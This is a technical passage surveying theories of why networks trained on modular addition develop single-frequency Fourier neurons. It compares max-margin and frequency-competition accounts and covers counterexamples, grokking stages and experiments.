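Choose some of the frequencies and give each one the group of eight neurons from the maximum-margin construction, with amplitude λ_k at frequency k. Set the weights of all other neurons to 0. The score of a candidate c then depends only on its offset d = a + b − c from the correct answer:

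$$F(d)=\sum_{k\text{ chosen}}4\lambda_k^3\cos_k(d).$$

The probability π(d) that the network assigns to a candidate also depends only on d. Gradient descent on cross-entropy pushes each candidate's score in proportion to e(d), which is 1 − π(0) for the correct answer and −π(d) for a wrong one. The values of e(d) sum to 0 over the candidates, and e(d) = e(−d).

Now take one neuron of frequency k. With the loss summed over the table, gradient descent moves its output weight w(c) in proportion to

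$$\sum_{a,b}\big(u(a)+v(b)\big)^2e(a+b-c)=2\sum_{a,b}u(a)\,v(b)\,e(a+b-c).$$

The squares drop out because the pushes add up to 0. Next, group the pairs by their sum s. Over the p pairs with the same sum, the products u(a)v(b) add up to

$$\frac{p\lambda_k^2}{2}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi ks}{p}+\varphi_w\Big),$$

where phase alignment has turned φ_u + φ_v into φ_w. This is a wave of frequency k in s. Multiplying it by e(s − c) and summing over s gives a wave in c with the same frequency and phase, scaled by the factor

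$$E_k=\sum_d e(d)\cos_k(d)=\sum_{d\ne0}\pi(d)\big(1-\cos_k(d)\big).$$

The change in w(c) is therefore pλ_kE_k times w(c) itself. The same calculation for the input weights gives pλ_kE_k times u(a) and v(b). Training only makes the neuron longer, and its amplitude obeys

$$\frac{d\lambda_k}{dt}=p\,\lambda_k^2E_k .$$

Neurons never gain new frequencies. Those whose weights are zero stay at zero, because the gradient of each weight contains other weights of the same neuron as factors.

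The network nevertheless fits the data perfectly. Even one frequency gives the correct answer the highest score, and since E_k is always positive, the amplitudes grow without limit and the loss goes to 0. The theorem of Lyu and Li then applies, so every direction the weights approach is a KKT point of the L2 margin problem, and none of these points contains the missing frequencies.

With a single chosen frequency, all the nonzero weights grow by the same factor, so the direction never changes and the starting point is already a KKT point. At p = 7, each neuron has a squared norm of 3 × 7λ²/2 = 10.5λ², which makes 84λ² for the group of eight. Rescaling to an L2 norm of 1 gives λ = 0.109, and the margin is

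$$4\lambda^3\big(1-\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{7}\big)=4\times0.00130\times0.377=0.00196 .$$

The network of 24 equal neurons that uses all three frequencies has an L2 margin of about 0.0035. The KKT point has 56% of that margin, so it is not the global optimum. At p = 113, the single-frequency KKT point has about 1% of the L2 margin of the corresponding network with all 56 frequencies.

Penalizing the L2 or L2,3 norm would not add frequencies to the network, because the penalty's gradient at each neuron is a multiple of the neuron's own weights and can only shrink the neuron. The best weights under an L2,3 penalty use every frequency, but gradient descent from this starting point can't reach them.

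Of course, real training starts from random weights that contain a little of every frequency. But having a little may not be enough. Suppose we add a group of eight neurons at a missing frequency m, with a small amplitude λ_m. The growth equation still holds for every group, so the ratio of the new amplitude to the old one changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\lambda_m}{\lambda_k}=p\,(\lambda_mE_m-\lambda_kE_k).$$

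At p = 7, the factor 1 − cos_k(d) lies between 0.377 and 1.901 for every wrong answer, so E_m is at most 5.05 times E_k. If λ_m starts below 19% of λ_k, the ratio λ_m/λ_k falls toward 0. Frequency m still grows, but its share of the normalized weights tends to 0. At p = 113, this is only guaranteed if λ_m starts below about 0.08% of λ_k, so the range of starting ratios that lead to this outcome could be much narrower for large p.

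### Why infinite width helps only at degree 2

A very wide network might avoid these traps, because with enough neurons, some will start out pointing in each useful direction. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved a theorem of this kind for infinitely wide networks, which they treat as distributions of neurons. They require the starting distribution to cover every direction and train on two classes with an exponentially tailed loss. If training converges, its limit has the globally largest margin. They leave proving convergence as an open question.

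Their theorem requires degree 2, and they say a key step of the proof works only in that case. The growth equation above may explain why. Its right side contains λ_k², so a neuron's percentage growth is proportional to its size, and a small neuron with a useful frequency falls behind a large neuron with a less useful one. In a network of degree 2, percentage growth doesn't depend on size, so a neuron that points in a better direction grows faster however small it is, and eventually catches up.

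So the theorem doesn't cover the quadratic network. It doesn't quite cover ReLU networks either, although they have degree 2, because the proof needs a smooth activation. It does cover a squared ReLU whose output weight is fixed at +1 or −1.

Ji and Telgarsky proved a version for finite width, also with squared ReLU. The result assumes that at some point in training, the neurons are within ε of their final directions, while those with positive signs and those with negative signs each still come within ε of every direction. The final margin is then at most 4ε below the best that infinite width allows. The assumption is hard to meet with many inputs. Modular addition at p = 71 has 142 one-hot inputs, and covering every direction in 142 dimensions to within 1/2 takes more than 2¹⁴¹ neurons.

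### The networks trained at p = 71

No theorem guarantees that gradient descent reaches the maximum margin in a finite quadratic network, so this has to be tested by experiment. Morwani and colleagues trained two 500-neuron networks on addition modulo 71 for 40,000 steps of gradient descent. One had quadratic neurons and an L2,3 penalty, and the other had ReLU neurons and an L2 penalty, both with strength 10⁻⁴. The learning rate started at 0.05 and doubled every thousand steps for the first 10,000, ending at 51.2. Without these increases, training would have almost stalled, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows.

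The normalized margin of the quadratic network approached the predicted maximum of 0.00046. To measure how close each neuron came to using a single frequency, Morwani and colleagues computed the share of its input weights, by squared strength, that belonged to its strongest frequency. For random Gaussian weights with 35 frequencies available, this share averages about 12%. By the end of training, the share was almost exactly 100% for all the quadratic neurons, and all 35 frequencies were present in the network.

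A penalty strength of 10⁻⁴ may not be small here. If the penalty is the cube of the norm, setting the derivative of φ(γ\*R³) + μR³ to zero shows that the best network assigns a total probability of μ/γ\*, or about 22%, to the wrong answers. This is far from the limit in the theorem of Wei and colleagues. But the best weights have the maximum margin at any strength that doesn't make them zero, so the prediction is the same.

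In the ReLU network, the shares clustered around 90%. The remaining 10% corresponds to an amplitude about a third that of the main frequency, which is not negligible. It is unclear whether this counts against the margin account, because the weights with the largest L2 margin in a ReLU network might themselves contain small amounts of other frequencies, or training might have stopped before reaching them.

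The quadratic run is good evidence that gradient descent can reach the maximum margin from a random start. But it used the penalty that matches the theorem, so it can't explain why single frequencies also appear under ordinary training. The theorems on losses with exponential tails don't apply to Gromov's networks, which were trained without a penalty. His squared-error loss can reach its minimum at finite weights, so training need not keep scaling them up.

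Without a penalty, Lyu and Li's guarantee applies only once the loss is tiny and every training answer is right. If neurons have settled on their frequencies by then, the cause must lie earlier in training, as the rival account proposes.

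## The rival account: frequencies compete during training

He and colleagues look for the cause of single-frequency neurons at the start of training, when the weights are tiny and every answer still has nearly the same probability. In their account, the frequency with the best start in each neuron outgrows the rest. This explanation doesn't require a penalty, a special norm or a global optimum, so it could apply to the ordinary training runs that the margin theorem doesn't cover.

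### The growth equations

The analysis uses the quadratic network in which both inputs share the weights u. Let α_k and β_k be the amplitudes of frequency k in a neuron's u and w, and let

$$D_k = 2\varphi_{u,k}-\varphi_{w,k}$$

be its *misalignment*, which is 0 when the phases are aligned. While the weights are small, lowering the loss means raising the average class-weighted margin. The loss over the full table is then approximately a constant minus one term for each neuron:

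$$E=2\sum_{a,b}u(a)\,u(b)\,w(a+b)=\frac{p^2}{2}\sum_k \alpha_k^2\,\beta_k\cos D_k .$$

Squares and constants drop out for the same reasons as in the one-neuron calculation behind the margin theorem. No term involves two neurons or two frequencies, so each frequency in each neuron grows independently. At this stage, frequencies compete only in how fast they grow.

A sinusoid of amplitude α over p points has squared norm pα²/2. Gradient flow on the weights therefore changes each amplitude at 2/p times the slope of E, and a similar calculation gives the phases:

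$$\begin{aligned}\frac{d\alpha_k}{dt}&=2p\,\alpha_k\beta_k\cos D_k,\\ \frac{d\beta_k}{dt}&=p\,\alpha_k^2\cos D_k,\\ \frac{dD_k}{dt}&=-p\Big(4\beta_k+\frac{\alpha_k^2}{\beta_k}\Big)\sin D_k .\end{aligned}$$

(The main text of the paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its appendix has the plus sign that the calculation gives.)

The amplitudes appear on the right-hand sides because the layers depend on each other. The output weights can only use a wave that the input weights produce, and strengthening a wave in the input weights only reduces the loss if the output weights use it. A frequency that is strong in both layers therefore grows faster, even as a percentage of its current size.

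The misalignment determines how the gradient acts. At 0 degrees it only increases the amplitudes, and at 90 degrees it only turns the phases. Beyond 90 degrees the amplitudes shrink until the phases have turned far enough, and then they grow. He and colleagues prove that two quantities stay constant throughout:

$$\alpha_k^2-2\beta_k^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha_k^2\,\beta_k\sin D_k .$$

The second implies that alignment must improve as the product α_k²β_k grows. If the product becomes eight times as large, sin D_k must fall to an eighth of its value.

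### How a small lead widens

Suppose two frequencies in a neuron are aligned and have α² = 2β², the ratio that growing frequencies approach. The second growth equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ², so 1/β falls at the constant rate 2p for both. If β starts at 0.0011 for one frequency and 0.0010 for the other, the reciprocals start at 909 and 1,000, and the gap between them stays at 91.

- When the leader has grown tenfold, to 0.011, the reciprocals are 91 and 182. The leader is now twice as large as its rival.
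- When the leader has grown a hundredfold, to 0.11, the reciprocals are 9 and 100, and the leader is eleven times as large.

Once the leader has grown by a factor of R, it is 1 + 0.1R times as large as its rival. If both frequencies instead grew exponentially at the same rate, the initial 10% lead would not change.

Misalignment also costs a frequency time. Take a neuron with two frequencies, A and B, whose amplitudes all start at κ. A starts 30 degrees out of alignment and B starts 90 degrees out. Solving the equations numerically gives the following, with time in units of 1/(pκ):

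| Time | Output amplitude of A | Misalignment of A | Output amplitude of B | Misalignment of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | κ | 30° | κ | 90° | 1 |
| 0.37 | 2κ | 2.0° | 1.4κ | 12° | 1.4 |
| 0.53 | 5κ | 0.1° | 2.4κ | 2.4° | 2.1 |
| 0.59 | 10κ | 0.0° | 3.0κ | 1.1° | 3.3 |
| 0.61 | 20κ | 0.0° | 3.6κ | 0.7° | 5.6 |

B is nearly aligned by the third row, but A is already twice as large, and the gap keeps growing. With 512 such neurons and κ = 0.0005, no score exceeds 0.01 in absolute value even in the last row, so the small-weight approximation still holds.

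By the same calculation, a phase misalignment of 30 degrees increases the time a frequency needs to become large by as much as starting 2% smaller would. A misalignment of 90 degrees has the same effect as starting 17% smaller, and one of 150 degrees has the same effect as starting about 50% smaller.

B never shrinks in this example. The equations don't remove a losing frequency, which only falls behind the leading one. A neuron's purity therefore depends on how far the leading frequency can grow before the scores become large and the equations stop applying. A smaller initialization leaves more room for growth, so it should give purer neurons.

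### What is proved and what is observed

The proofs in He and colleagues' paper all concern the early stage of training on the full table under gradient flow. The most complete proof covers neurons that start with a single frequency. It shows that the other frequencies stay negligible while the weights remain within a constant factor of their starting size, and it bounds the error from treating the answers as equally probable.

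Two further results ignore that error. The first is that the phases align. The second assumes that all frequencies start with the same amplitude in both layers. The frequency with the smallest misalignment then exceeds all the others in amplitude by any given factor within a time of order (log p)/(pκ), with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows.

The error bound covers enough growth for the phases to align, since A's misalignment fell from 30 degrees to 2 while its amplitude doubled. But it doesn't cover enough growth for one frequency to dominate. At p = 23 there are 11 frequencies, and with random phases the two smallest misalignments average 15 and 30 degrees. Under the growth equations, a frequency starting at 15 degrees must grow about 500-fold to become ten times as large as one starting at 30. Ordinary random weights usually give the leading frequency a larger initial advantage,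 because their amplitudes also differ. Still, the proofs establish this competition only in an idealized system, and whether a real network stays close to that system for long enough depends on how small its initial weights are.

Simulations support the mechanism. He and colleagues tracked every frequency in a quadratic neuron trained from a small random initialization. The frequency that came to dominate had started with a comparatively large amplitude and a small misalignment. It grew slowly at first and then accelerated sharply.

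The evidence for ReLU networks is more indirect. The networks with the cleanest sinusoids had ReLU neurons and used AdamW, and the growth equations cover neither. To justify studying the quadratic network, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power and the exponential, but fell to about 4% with the identity and the cube. The trained weights evidently rely on the even part of the activation, which the square also has. But the test only concerns the finished weights and doesn't show that ReLU networks reach them through the same competition between frequencies.

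Quadratic networks often train badly. A few neurons with well-aligned initial phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. The growth equations predict this, because a neuron's small lead over other neurons widens just as a frequency's lead over other frequencies does.

He and colleagues also calculate what happens to a ReLU neuron that has a single frequency k. The gradient mainly reinforces k, but it also pushes the weights toward multiples of k, with a strength that falls roughly as the square of the multiple. When the phases are aligned, their formulas give these strengths relative to the push at k:

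| Multiple of k | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 0 | 60% | 0 | 14% |
| Output weights | 20% | 9% | 5% | 3% |

In their experiment, a neuron that started at frequency 1 had small amounts of the predicted frequencies, 3 and 5, in its input weights after 30,000 steps. So a ReLU neuron may not settle on a pure sinusoid even if one frequency clearly dominates. This leakage might explain the 10% of squared strength that Morwani and colleagues' ReLU neurons had outside their main frequency.

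### Competition for a fixed amount of norm

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* changes the training method so that a losing frequency does shrink. Each neuron has separate lists u, v and w, all of norm 1, and a scale a > 0 that multiplies its output. In the first stage of training, a stays small and constant, while the lists follow *projected gradient flow*, which leaves out the part of the gradient that would change their norms. The scores therefore stay small throughout this stage.

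Consider modular addition with aligned phases, and suppose that frequency k has the same share r_k² of the squared norm in all three lists. In suitable units of time, the amplitudes follow

$$\frac{dr_k}{dt}=r_k^2-\lambda r_k,\qquad \lambda=\sum_j r_j^3 .$$

The first term is the growth from before, and the second keeps the norm at 1. A frequency now grows only if its amplitude is above λ, an average of the amplitudes weighted toward the larger ones. If two frequencies differ in amplitude by 10%, their amplitudes are 0.740 and 0.673 and λ is 0.710, so the first grows and the second shrinks. As r_1 approaches 1, so does λ, and the second frequency decays exponentially.

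For a general group, the Fourier coefficient of a list at an irreducible representation ρ is a matrix, written û[ρ] for u. The paper shows that the flow climbs the *energy*

$$\Omega=\sum_{\rho} d_\rho\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\hat w[\rho]^{*}\,\hat v[\rho]\,\hat u[\rho]\big)$$

as steeply as the fixed norms allow. The sum runs over the nontrivial representations, d_ρ is the dimension, the asterisk denotes the conjugate transpose, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The main theorem says that from a random start, with probability 1, each neuron converges to a single nontrivial irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. The three remaining matrices have rank one, and each is a positive multiple of a product of the other two, with a conjugate transpose where needed. These are the weights of the form x^⊤ρ(g)y that also maximize a neuron's average margin.

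The proof considers every point where the flow could come to rest. An even split between two frequencies is one of them, because neither has a lead. But any small lead grows and carries the flow away, which makes this point a *saddle*. The paper shows that the starting points from which the flow ends at such saddles have total volume zero.

A different argument rules out resting points with negative energy. At each representation, the differences between the squared norms of the three matrices are scaled by a common factor, which would grow without limit if the energy stayed negative. Because the norms are fixed, the energy can stay negative only if all the differences start at zero, which again has probability 0. This leaves only neurons with a single representation and positive energy.

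This result is stronger than the one for frequencies that evolve independently, since it covers random amplitudes and phases together and all finite groups. It still relies on the approximate loss. The paper bounds the difference between the exact and approximate training paths over any fixed length of time, and the bound shrinks as a does. A smaller a also slows training in proportion, but the bound depends on time only through the product of a and the training time. For a given start and degree of purity, a small enough a therefore keeps the two paths close until training reaches that purity.

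The scale a grows only in a second stage, while the directions of the weights stay frozen. If the correct answer already has the highest score on every input and all neurons share one scale, a grows at least like log t and the loss falls like 1/t. Ordinary training, by contrast, changes directions and scales at the same time.

In experiments on the permutations of four objects, a neuron's initial weights mattered more than the energy it could reach. That energy is highest for the sign representation and falls with dimension, yet more neurons learned higher-dimensional representations. Random initial weights contain more of these, and competition during training amplifies the advantage. The result doesn't contradict the margin theorem for groups, whose weighting of the wrong answers removes the preference for low dimensions.

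### Dormant and active neurons

Neurons stop being independent once some of them have grown large. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe what happens next in two-layer networks trained from small weights with a squared-error loss. They divide the neurons into *dormant* ones, which are still too small to affect the output, and *active* ones. Let r(x) be the *residual*, the difference between the target and the output of the active neurons at input x. The *utility* of a dormant neuron with weights θ and output f_i is

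$$U_i(\theta)=\mathbb E_x\big[\langle f_i(x;\theta),\,r(x)\rangle\big],$$

which measures how well its output matches what is still missing. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns toward weights with higher utility and slowly grows, while the loss stays on a plateau. This lasts until one neuron is large enough to affect the output.
2. That neuron joins the active ones, which together reduce the loss until it stops falling. The residual changes, and so does the utility of every neuron that is still dormant.

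In the quadratic network, the utility has degree 3, so a dormant neuron's direction changes at a speed proportional to its norm, and the norm grows at a rate proportional to its square. A neuron that starts with a tiny norm can therefore turn a long way while its norm stays tiny. The time before it becomes active is roughly proportional to the reciprocal of its initial norm, just as 1/β sets the time in the two-frequency race. At the start of training no neuron is active, so the residual equals the target. For a neuron whose output weights sum to zero, the utility is then proportional to the average class-weighted margin.

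This account differs from He and colleagues' after the first drop in the loss. Once the active neurons reproduce one frequency's part of the target, that part disappears from the residual, and dormant neurons can no longer reduce the loss by matching it. This pushes neurons toward different frequencies, an effect missing from the early equations. Kunin and colleagues report that quadratic networks trained on modular addition learn features one after another, in decreasing order of the magnitude of their Fourier coefficients.

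Kunin and colleagues prove that gradient flow matches this alternating scheme in the limit of vanishing initial weights, but only for diagonal linear networks, a much simpler model in which each output coefficient is the product of two weights. A general proof for other networks remains open.

Tian's earlier paper, *Composing global optimizers to reasoning tasks via algebraic objects in neural nets* (2024), examined the solutions themselves. According to He and colleagues, it writes a modified squared-error loss in terms of products of three Fourier coefficients, two from the input weights and one from the output weights, summed over all neurons. In an approximate analysis of very wide networks, training drives these sums toward 1 when the three frequencies match and toward 0 when they don't. The mismatched sums are zero if every neuron has a single frequency, but they could also be zero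 if neurons with several frequencies cancel each other's products. The loss alone therefore doesn't force each neuron to have one frequency.

Tian's *A framework on dynamics of feature emergence and delayed generalization* (2025) divides training into three stages. In the first, the hidden features barely change. In the second, neurons learn features independently, and this is when the frequencies compete. In the third, the neurons interact.

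### The same product early and late in training

For modular addition, the margin argument, the growth equations and the energy all contain the same expression at each frequency:

$$|\hat u(k)|\,|\hat v(k)|\,|\hat w(k)|\cos\big(\varphi_{u,k}+\varphi_{v,k}-\varphi_{w,k}\big).$$

This product favors a single frequency at a fixed norm and also makes a frequency that is ahead grow faster. Both accounts therefore predict aligned, single-frequency neurons, so we can't determine which is right by finding such neurons in a trained network.

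The two accounts differ over when this product matters. Early in training, all p² pairs have nearly equal influence on the gradient, so training increases the average margin. Under a loss with an exponential tail, the pairs with the smallest margins dominate the gradient later, and the average margin serves only as a bound in the proof of the margin theorem. If competition is the cause, neurons should settle on their frequencies while the loss is still close to its starting value of log p per pair. The margin theorem does not predict when this happens, because it concerns only the final weights.

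The accounts also differ in what is maximized. In the early equations, each neuron's weights change in small local steps that increase that neuron's own energy. For modular addition, these steps are enough to reach the highest energy a single neuron can have, because the maximum is the same for every frequency. They don't guarantee a large margin for the whole network. If every neuron in a quadratic network had the same frequency at p = 113, each would have the highest possible energy, but the network would have at most 0.15% of the largest L2,3 margin. The early equations don't rule this out, because in them the random initial weights determine the mixture of frequencies.

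## Tests of what makes neurons single-frequency

Since both accounts predict the same kind of neuron, tests have to look at timing, small penalties and narrow networks:

| | Competition | Margin maximization |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | while the loss is still near log p | after the network fits its training data |
| Tiny penalty or none | single frequencies appear anyway, if the initial weights are small | training may still get there, but very slowly |
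| One neuron or a few | each neuron still settles on a frequency | no prediction |

Squaring neurons don't need late margin maximization to specialize, because competition between frequencies can finish early. In the earlier example with frequencies A and B, the output amplitude of A reached 5.6 times that of B, giving A 97% of the squared strength, before any score exceeded 0.01. In the two-stage training in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, neurons also specialize before the stage that the paper calls margin maximization. However, both examples start with tiny scores, unlike much ordinary training.

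### One neuron that keeps every frequency

A network with a single neuron is a useful test because frequencies compete inside each neuron, while the margin theorem needs many neurons. In 2026 Claude Fable 5, a language model made by Anthropic, posed this case as an open problem under the direction of the mathematician Lionel Levine. In the problem, one ReLU neuron that responds to at least one pair at the start is trained on the full table with cross-entropy and no weight decay. The question is whether its weights, rescaled to norm 1, converge to a single frequency with probability 1.

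Gautam Memana showed in August 2026 that they do not, in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*. Let p be at least 5, so that there is more than one frequency, and start the neuron at

$$u(0)=v(0)=\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2},\qquad u(a)=v(a)=-B\ \ (a\ne0),\qquad w(0)=-A,\qquad w(c)=0\ \ (c\neq0),$$

where ε, A and B are positive and B is larger than ε/2.

1. The sum u(a) + v(b) is positive only for the pair (0, 0), where it equals ε. The neuron outputs 0 for every other pair, so only (0, 0) affects training.
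2. The correct answer to 0 + 0 is 0, and the neuron lowers the score of this answer because w(0) is negative. Gradient descent therefore raises w(0) and also turns the neuron down.
3. Let s be u(0) + v(0), and let g be the gap between the other output weights and w(0). Both shrink, but g² − ps²/(2(p − 1)) stays constant. If A² is larger than pε²/(2(p − 1)), s reaches 0 while g is still positive.
4. The neuron now outputs 0 for every pair. Its gradient vanishes and its weights never change again.

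With p = 7, ε = 0.1 and A = 1, the gap has only fallen from 1 to 0.997 when the neuron dies. In the frozen weights, each of the three lists has one value at position 0 and another value at every other position. Apart from a constant, each list is a multiple of a one-hot list, which contains every frequency equally. Each frequency therefore has 2/(p − 1) of the squared strength, or a third at p = 7.

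The conditions are strict inequalities, so neurons that start close enough to this one also die with a mixture of frequencies. Random Gaussian weights therefore have a positive but small probability of starting there. The p sums u(a) + v(a), for a = 0, 1, ..., p−1, are independent, and each is positive with probability 1/2. If only one pair activates the neuron, at most one of these sums is positive, which happens with probability (p + 1)/2^p. This upper bound is 6% at p = 7 and about 3 in a million at p = 23. It covers only this construction, and neurons may also die from other starting points.

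An appendix drafted by the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol describes a neuron that doesn't die but still fails to become single-frequency. Here w(0) starts above the other output weights, so the neuron raises the correct score at (0, 0), and training strengthens it indefinitely. As u(0) grows, the pairs (0, j) come close to activating the neuron too. The neuron would favor the wrong answer on those pairs, so the gradient lowers v(j) just enough to hold u(0) + v(j) at 0. The same happens for the pairs (j, 0). The neuron ends up memorizing only the table entry for (0, 0), where the loss goes to 0. The loss on every other pair stays at log p, so the average loss approaches (p² − 1)/p² times log p. The frequencies again have equal shares.

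Neither result contradicts the margin theorems. Morwani and colleagues' theorem applies to networks of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons. A single neuron also can't have a positive margin over the full table. The theorems about the direction of the weights require the loss to become tiny, which it doesn't here.

The proofs about competition also cover only squaring neurons. These respond to negative inputs as well as positive ones, so a small lead can keep growing. A ReLU neuron has a dead zone, where its output and gradient are exactly 0, so training can stop before any lead develops. The appendix extends the counterexample to gradient descent with a fixed step size and to smooth activations with a dead zone. The problem remains open for activations like softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is positive everywhere.

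Even a neuron trained on the full modular addition table doesn't always end up with a single frequency. The dead neuron matters little for wide networks, because it contributes nothing to their answers. The memorizing neuron matters more, especially when the network is trained on only part of the table.

### When some sums are missing

The margin theorem relies on a certificate that gives all p² pairs equal weight, which isn't possible if some of them are missing from the training data. The maximum-margin network for the full table still has margin γ\* on the pairs that remain, but other networks may now do better. One candidate is the network that memorizes each pair with two neurons. With n training pairs its L2,3 margin is 2/(3√3 n), which is larger than γ\* if

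$$n<\sqrt{2p}\,(p-1).$$

At p = 113, this threshold is 1,683 pairs, or 13% of the table. With fewer training pairs, the full-table solution does not have the largest margin. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the table, where this memorizing network has a smaller margin than the sinusoids, but some other network might still have a larger margin than the sinusoids.

Missing pairs also disturb the competition. Early in training, the push on u(a) comes mainly from the sum of v(b)w(a + b) over the training pairs that contain a. If each pair is in the training data with probability ρ, this equals ρ times the full sum plus a random error. For independent random weights, the error is typically √((1 − ρ)/ρ) times as large as the rest. For a neuron with one aligned frequency, the p terms add up instead of partly canceling, and the relative error is smaller by a factor of √(2/p):

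| | Relative error with random weights | Relative error with one aligned frequency |
|---|---|---|
| p = 23, 75% of pairs | 58% | 17% |
| p = 113, 30% of pairs | 153% | 20% |

The terms with u(a), which cancel over the full table, add errors of similar size. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind that also allows for wrong labels. The competition between frequencies therefore starts out noisy but becomes clearer as one frequency grows larger than the others. We should expect neurons to have a dominant frequency and some noise at the others.

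### Grokking in three stages

He and colleagues produced *grokking*, the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, with a ReLU network at p = 23, using 75% of the table and a weight decay of 2.0. They divide the run into three stages:

1. *Memorization*, until about step 2,200. The weights grow quickly and the network fits all its training pairs. It also gets about 70% of the held-out pairs right, but only because it applies the same weights to both inputs, so learning (b, a) also teaches it (a, b). About 22/23 × 75%, or 72%, of held-out pairs have such a mirror image in the training data. On the rest the network fails completely.
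2. *Fast generalization*, until about step 10,000. The strongest frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and the test loss drops sharply.
3. *Slow cleanup*. The training loss is close to 0, so weight decay dominates and the weights shrink. Test accuracy creeps up to 100%.

By the end of memorization, the neurons already showed a single-frequency pattern, with noise at other frequencies, and their phases were roughly aligned. This favors the competition account, because the pattern appeared before the long period in which weight decay could enlarge the margin. The evidence isn't decisive, because the training loss had fallen close to 0 by then, and the competition account predicts that neurons settle while the loss is still high.

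The later cleanup fits both accounts. Weight decay shrinks all frequencies by the same percentage at each step, so only those that the gradient keeps rebuilding remain. Removing weights that don't help the training pairs with the smallest margins also raises the normalized margin.

Wang and colleagues describe weight decay as a threshold for survival. Suppose a frequency has the same amplitude x in all three lists of a neuron's weights and its phases are aligned. Its growth then follows

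$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Cx^2-\lambda x,$$

where λ is the strength of weight decay and C is a constant. The frequency grows only if x is above λ/C. Without weight decay a losing frequency merely falls behind, but with it the frequency can disappear.

To test this, they trained networks on 80% of the table, with random labels on a tenth of the training pairs. In the run they examined closely, most neurons shrank toward 0 and a few grew. The growing neurons had a dominant frequency, and accuracy improved as they grew. Wang and colleagues also varied the weight decay:

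| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | fits all the training data, including the random labels, and gets 0% of held-out pairs right |
| 0.0001 | fits nearly all the training data and generalizes |
| 0.0005 | generalizes and ignores the random labels |
| 0.001 | fails to converge |

The first row shows that competition doesn't guarantee generalization from part of the addition table, but weight decay isn't always necessary for it. Gromov's networks generalized without weight decay, and *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports a network that groks at the same step with or without it. Both used a squared-error loss, to which the theorems about exponentially tailed losses don't apply, and both still learned Fourier features. The late margin maximization that those theorems describe therefore can't be necessary for Fourier features.

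### Large initial weights

An older account of grokking gives the margin a larger role. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) analyzed quadratic networks that start in the *kernel regime*, where the weights change so little that the network in effect combines the random features it started with. They prove that such a network can fit its training data but can't generalize well unless it sees at least a constant fraction of all the data, however large p is. The proof assumes that the training method treats all the numbers alike.

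They also prove that a network with a large margin relative to its largest single weight can generalize from far fewer pairs, about p^{5/3} of the p², up to constant and logarithmic factors. They measure the margin against the largest weight because Adam appears to favor that norm. The theorem explains why a wide margin on known sums leads to correct answers on unseen ones, but it does not address how many frequencies a neuron has.

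The experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues bear more directly on timing. In networks with standard initial weights, the features barely changed until the network had fitted its training data and then changed drastically, which is the order the margin account predicts. But when the initial weights were made smaller, the delay between fitting and generalizing shrank and eventually disappeared. The timing therefore depends on the size of the initial weights. When they are small, competition can occur before the network fits anything, rather than after it has fitted the data with random features.

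### Features that change while the loss stays flat

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) give the clearest evidence of late change in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. They trained ReLU networks with 512 neurons at p = 31 on a random 80% of the table. The hidden weights started large and moved by a fixed step length however small the gradient was, so they could keep moving while the loss stayed flat. Both layers had weight decay. They chose the settings and a window, from update 4,500 to 12,000, before drawing the 20 runs they evaluated.

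| During the window | Result over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% at every update |
| Variation in training loss | 6.3% to 7.8%, at a level of about 1.5 |
| Held-out accuracy | from 0% to between 92% and 98% |
| Fourier fraction | from about 0.02 to about 0.115 |

The *Fourier fraction* is the share of the variation in the hidden neurons' activity that depends only on a + b. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that it is 2/5 in the maximum-margin network. That network has squaring neurons, and the value for ReLU neurons is different, so the gap between 0.115 and 2/5 does not show that 0.115 is far from the final structure.

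To find it, take a ReLU neuron with a single frequency and equal input amplitudes. Its activity is proportional to ReLU(cos x + cos y), where x and y are the angles for the two inputs. Averaging over all pairs with the same sum leaves (2/π)|cos((x + y)/2)|. For large p, the variance of this average, divided by the total variance, is

$$\frac{\frac{4}{\pi^2}\left(\frac12-\frac{4}{\pi^2}\right)}{\frac12-\frac{16}{\pi^4}}=\frac{0.0384}{0.3357}\approx0.114 .$$

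The networks reached almost exactly this value. The same calculation for neurons split evenly between two unrelated frequencies gives only about 0.04. The neurons were therefore probably close to single-frequency by the end of the window, although the Fourier fraction averages over the whole network and doesn't measure each neuron's purity.

The structure became visible long after competition from small weights would have produced it, but while the total loss was still about 1,150 over the 768 training pairs. Lyu and Li's theorem applies only once the total loss is below 0.69, so neither theory covers this stage of training.

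The frequencies may also have been present in the weights before they became visible. The initial hidden weights had a norm of about 768, and weight decay multiplied them by 0.99955 at each update. Their remaining contribution had a norm of about 101 at the start of the window and 3.5 at the end, while all the learned updates together could contribute at most 67. Part of the rise in the Fourier fraction could therefore come from the decay of the initial random weights. Measuring the learned part alone would show whether neurons developed their frequencies during the window or earlier.

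A network's accuracy on held-out pairs is a late indicator of when its hidden neurons form useful features. At each checkpoint, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a separate output layer to the hidden neurons' activity on the training pairs. In every run, this layer reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs by update 6,500, at least 3,000 updates before the network itself did.

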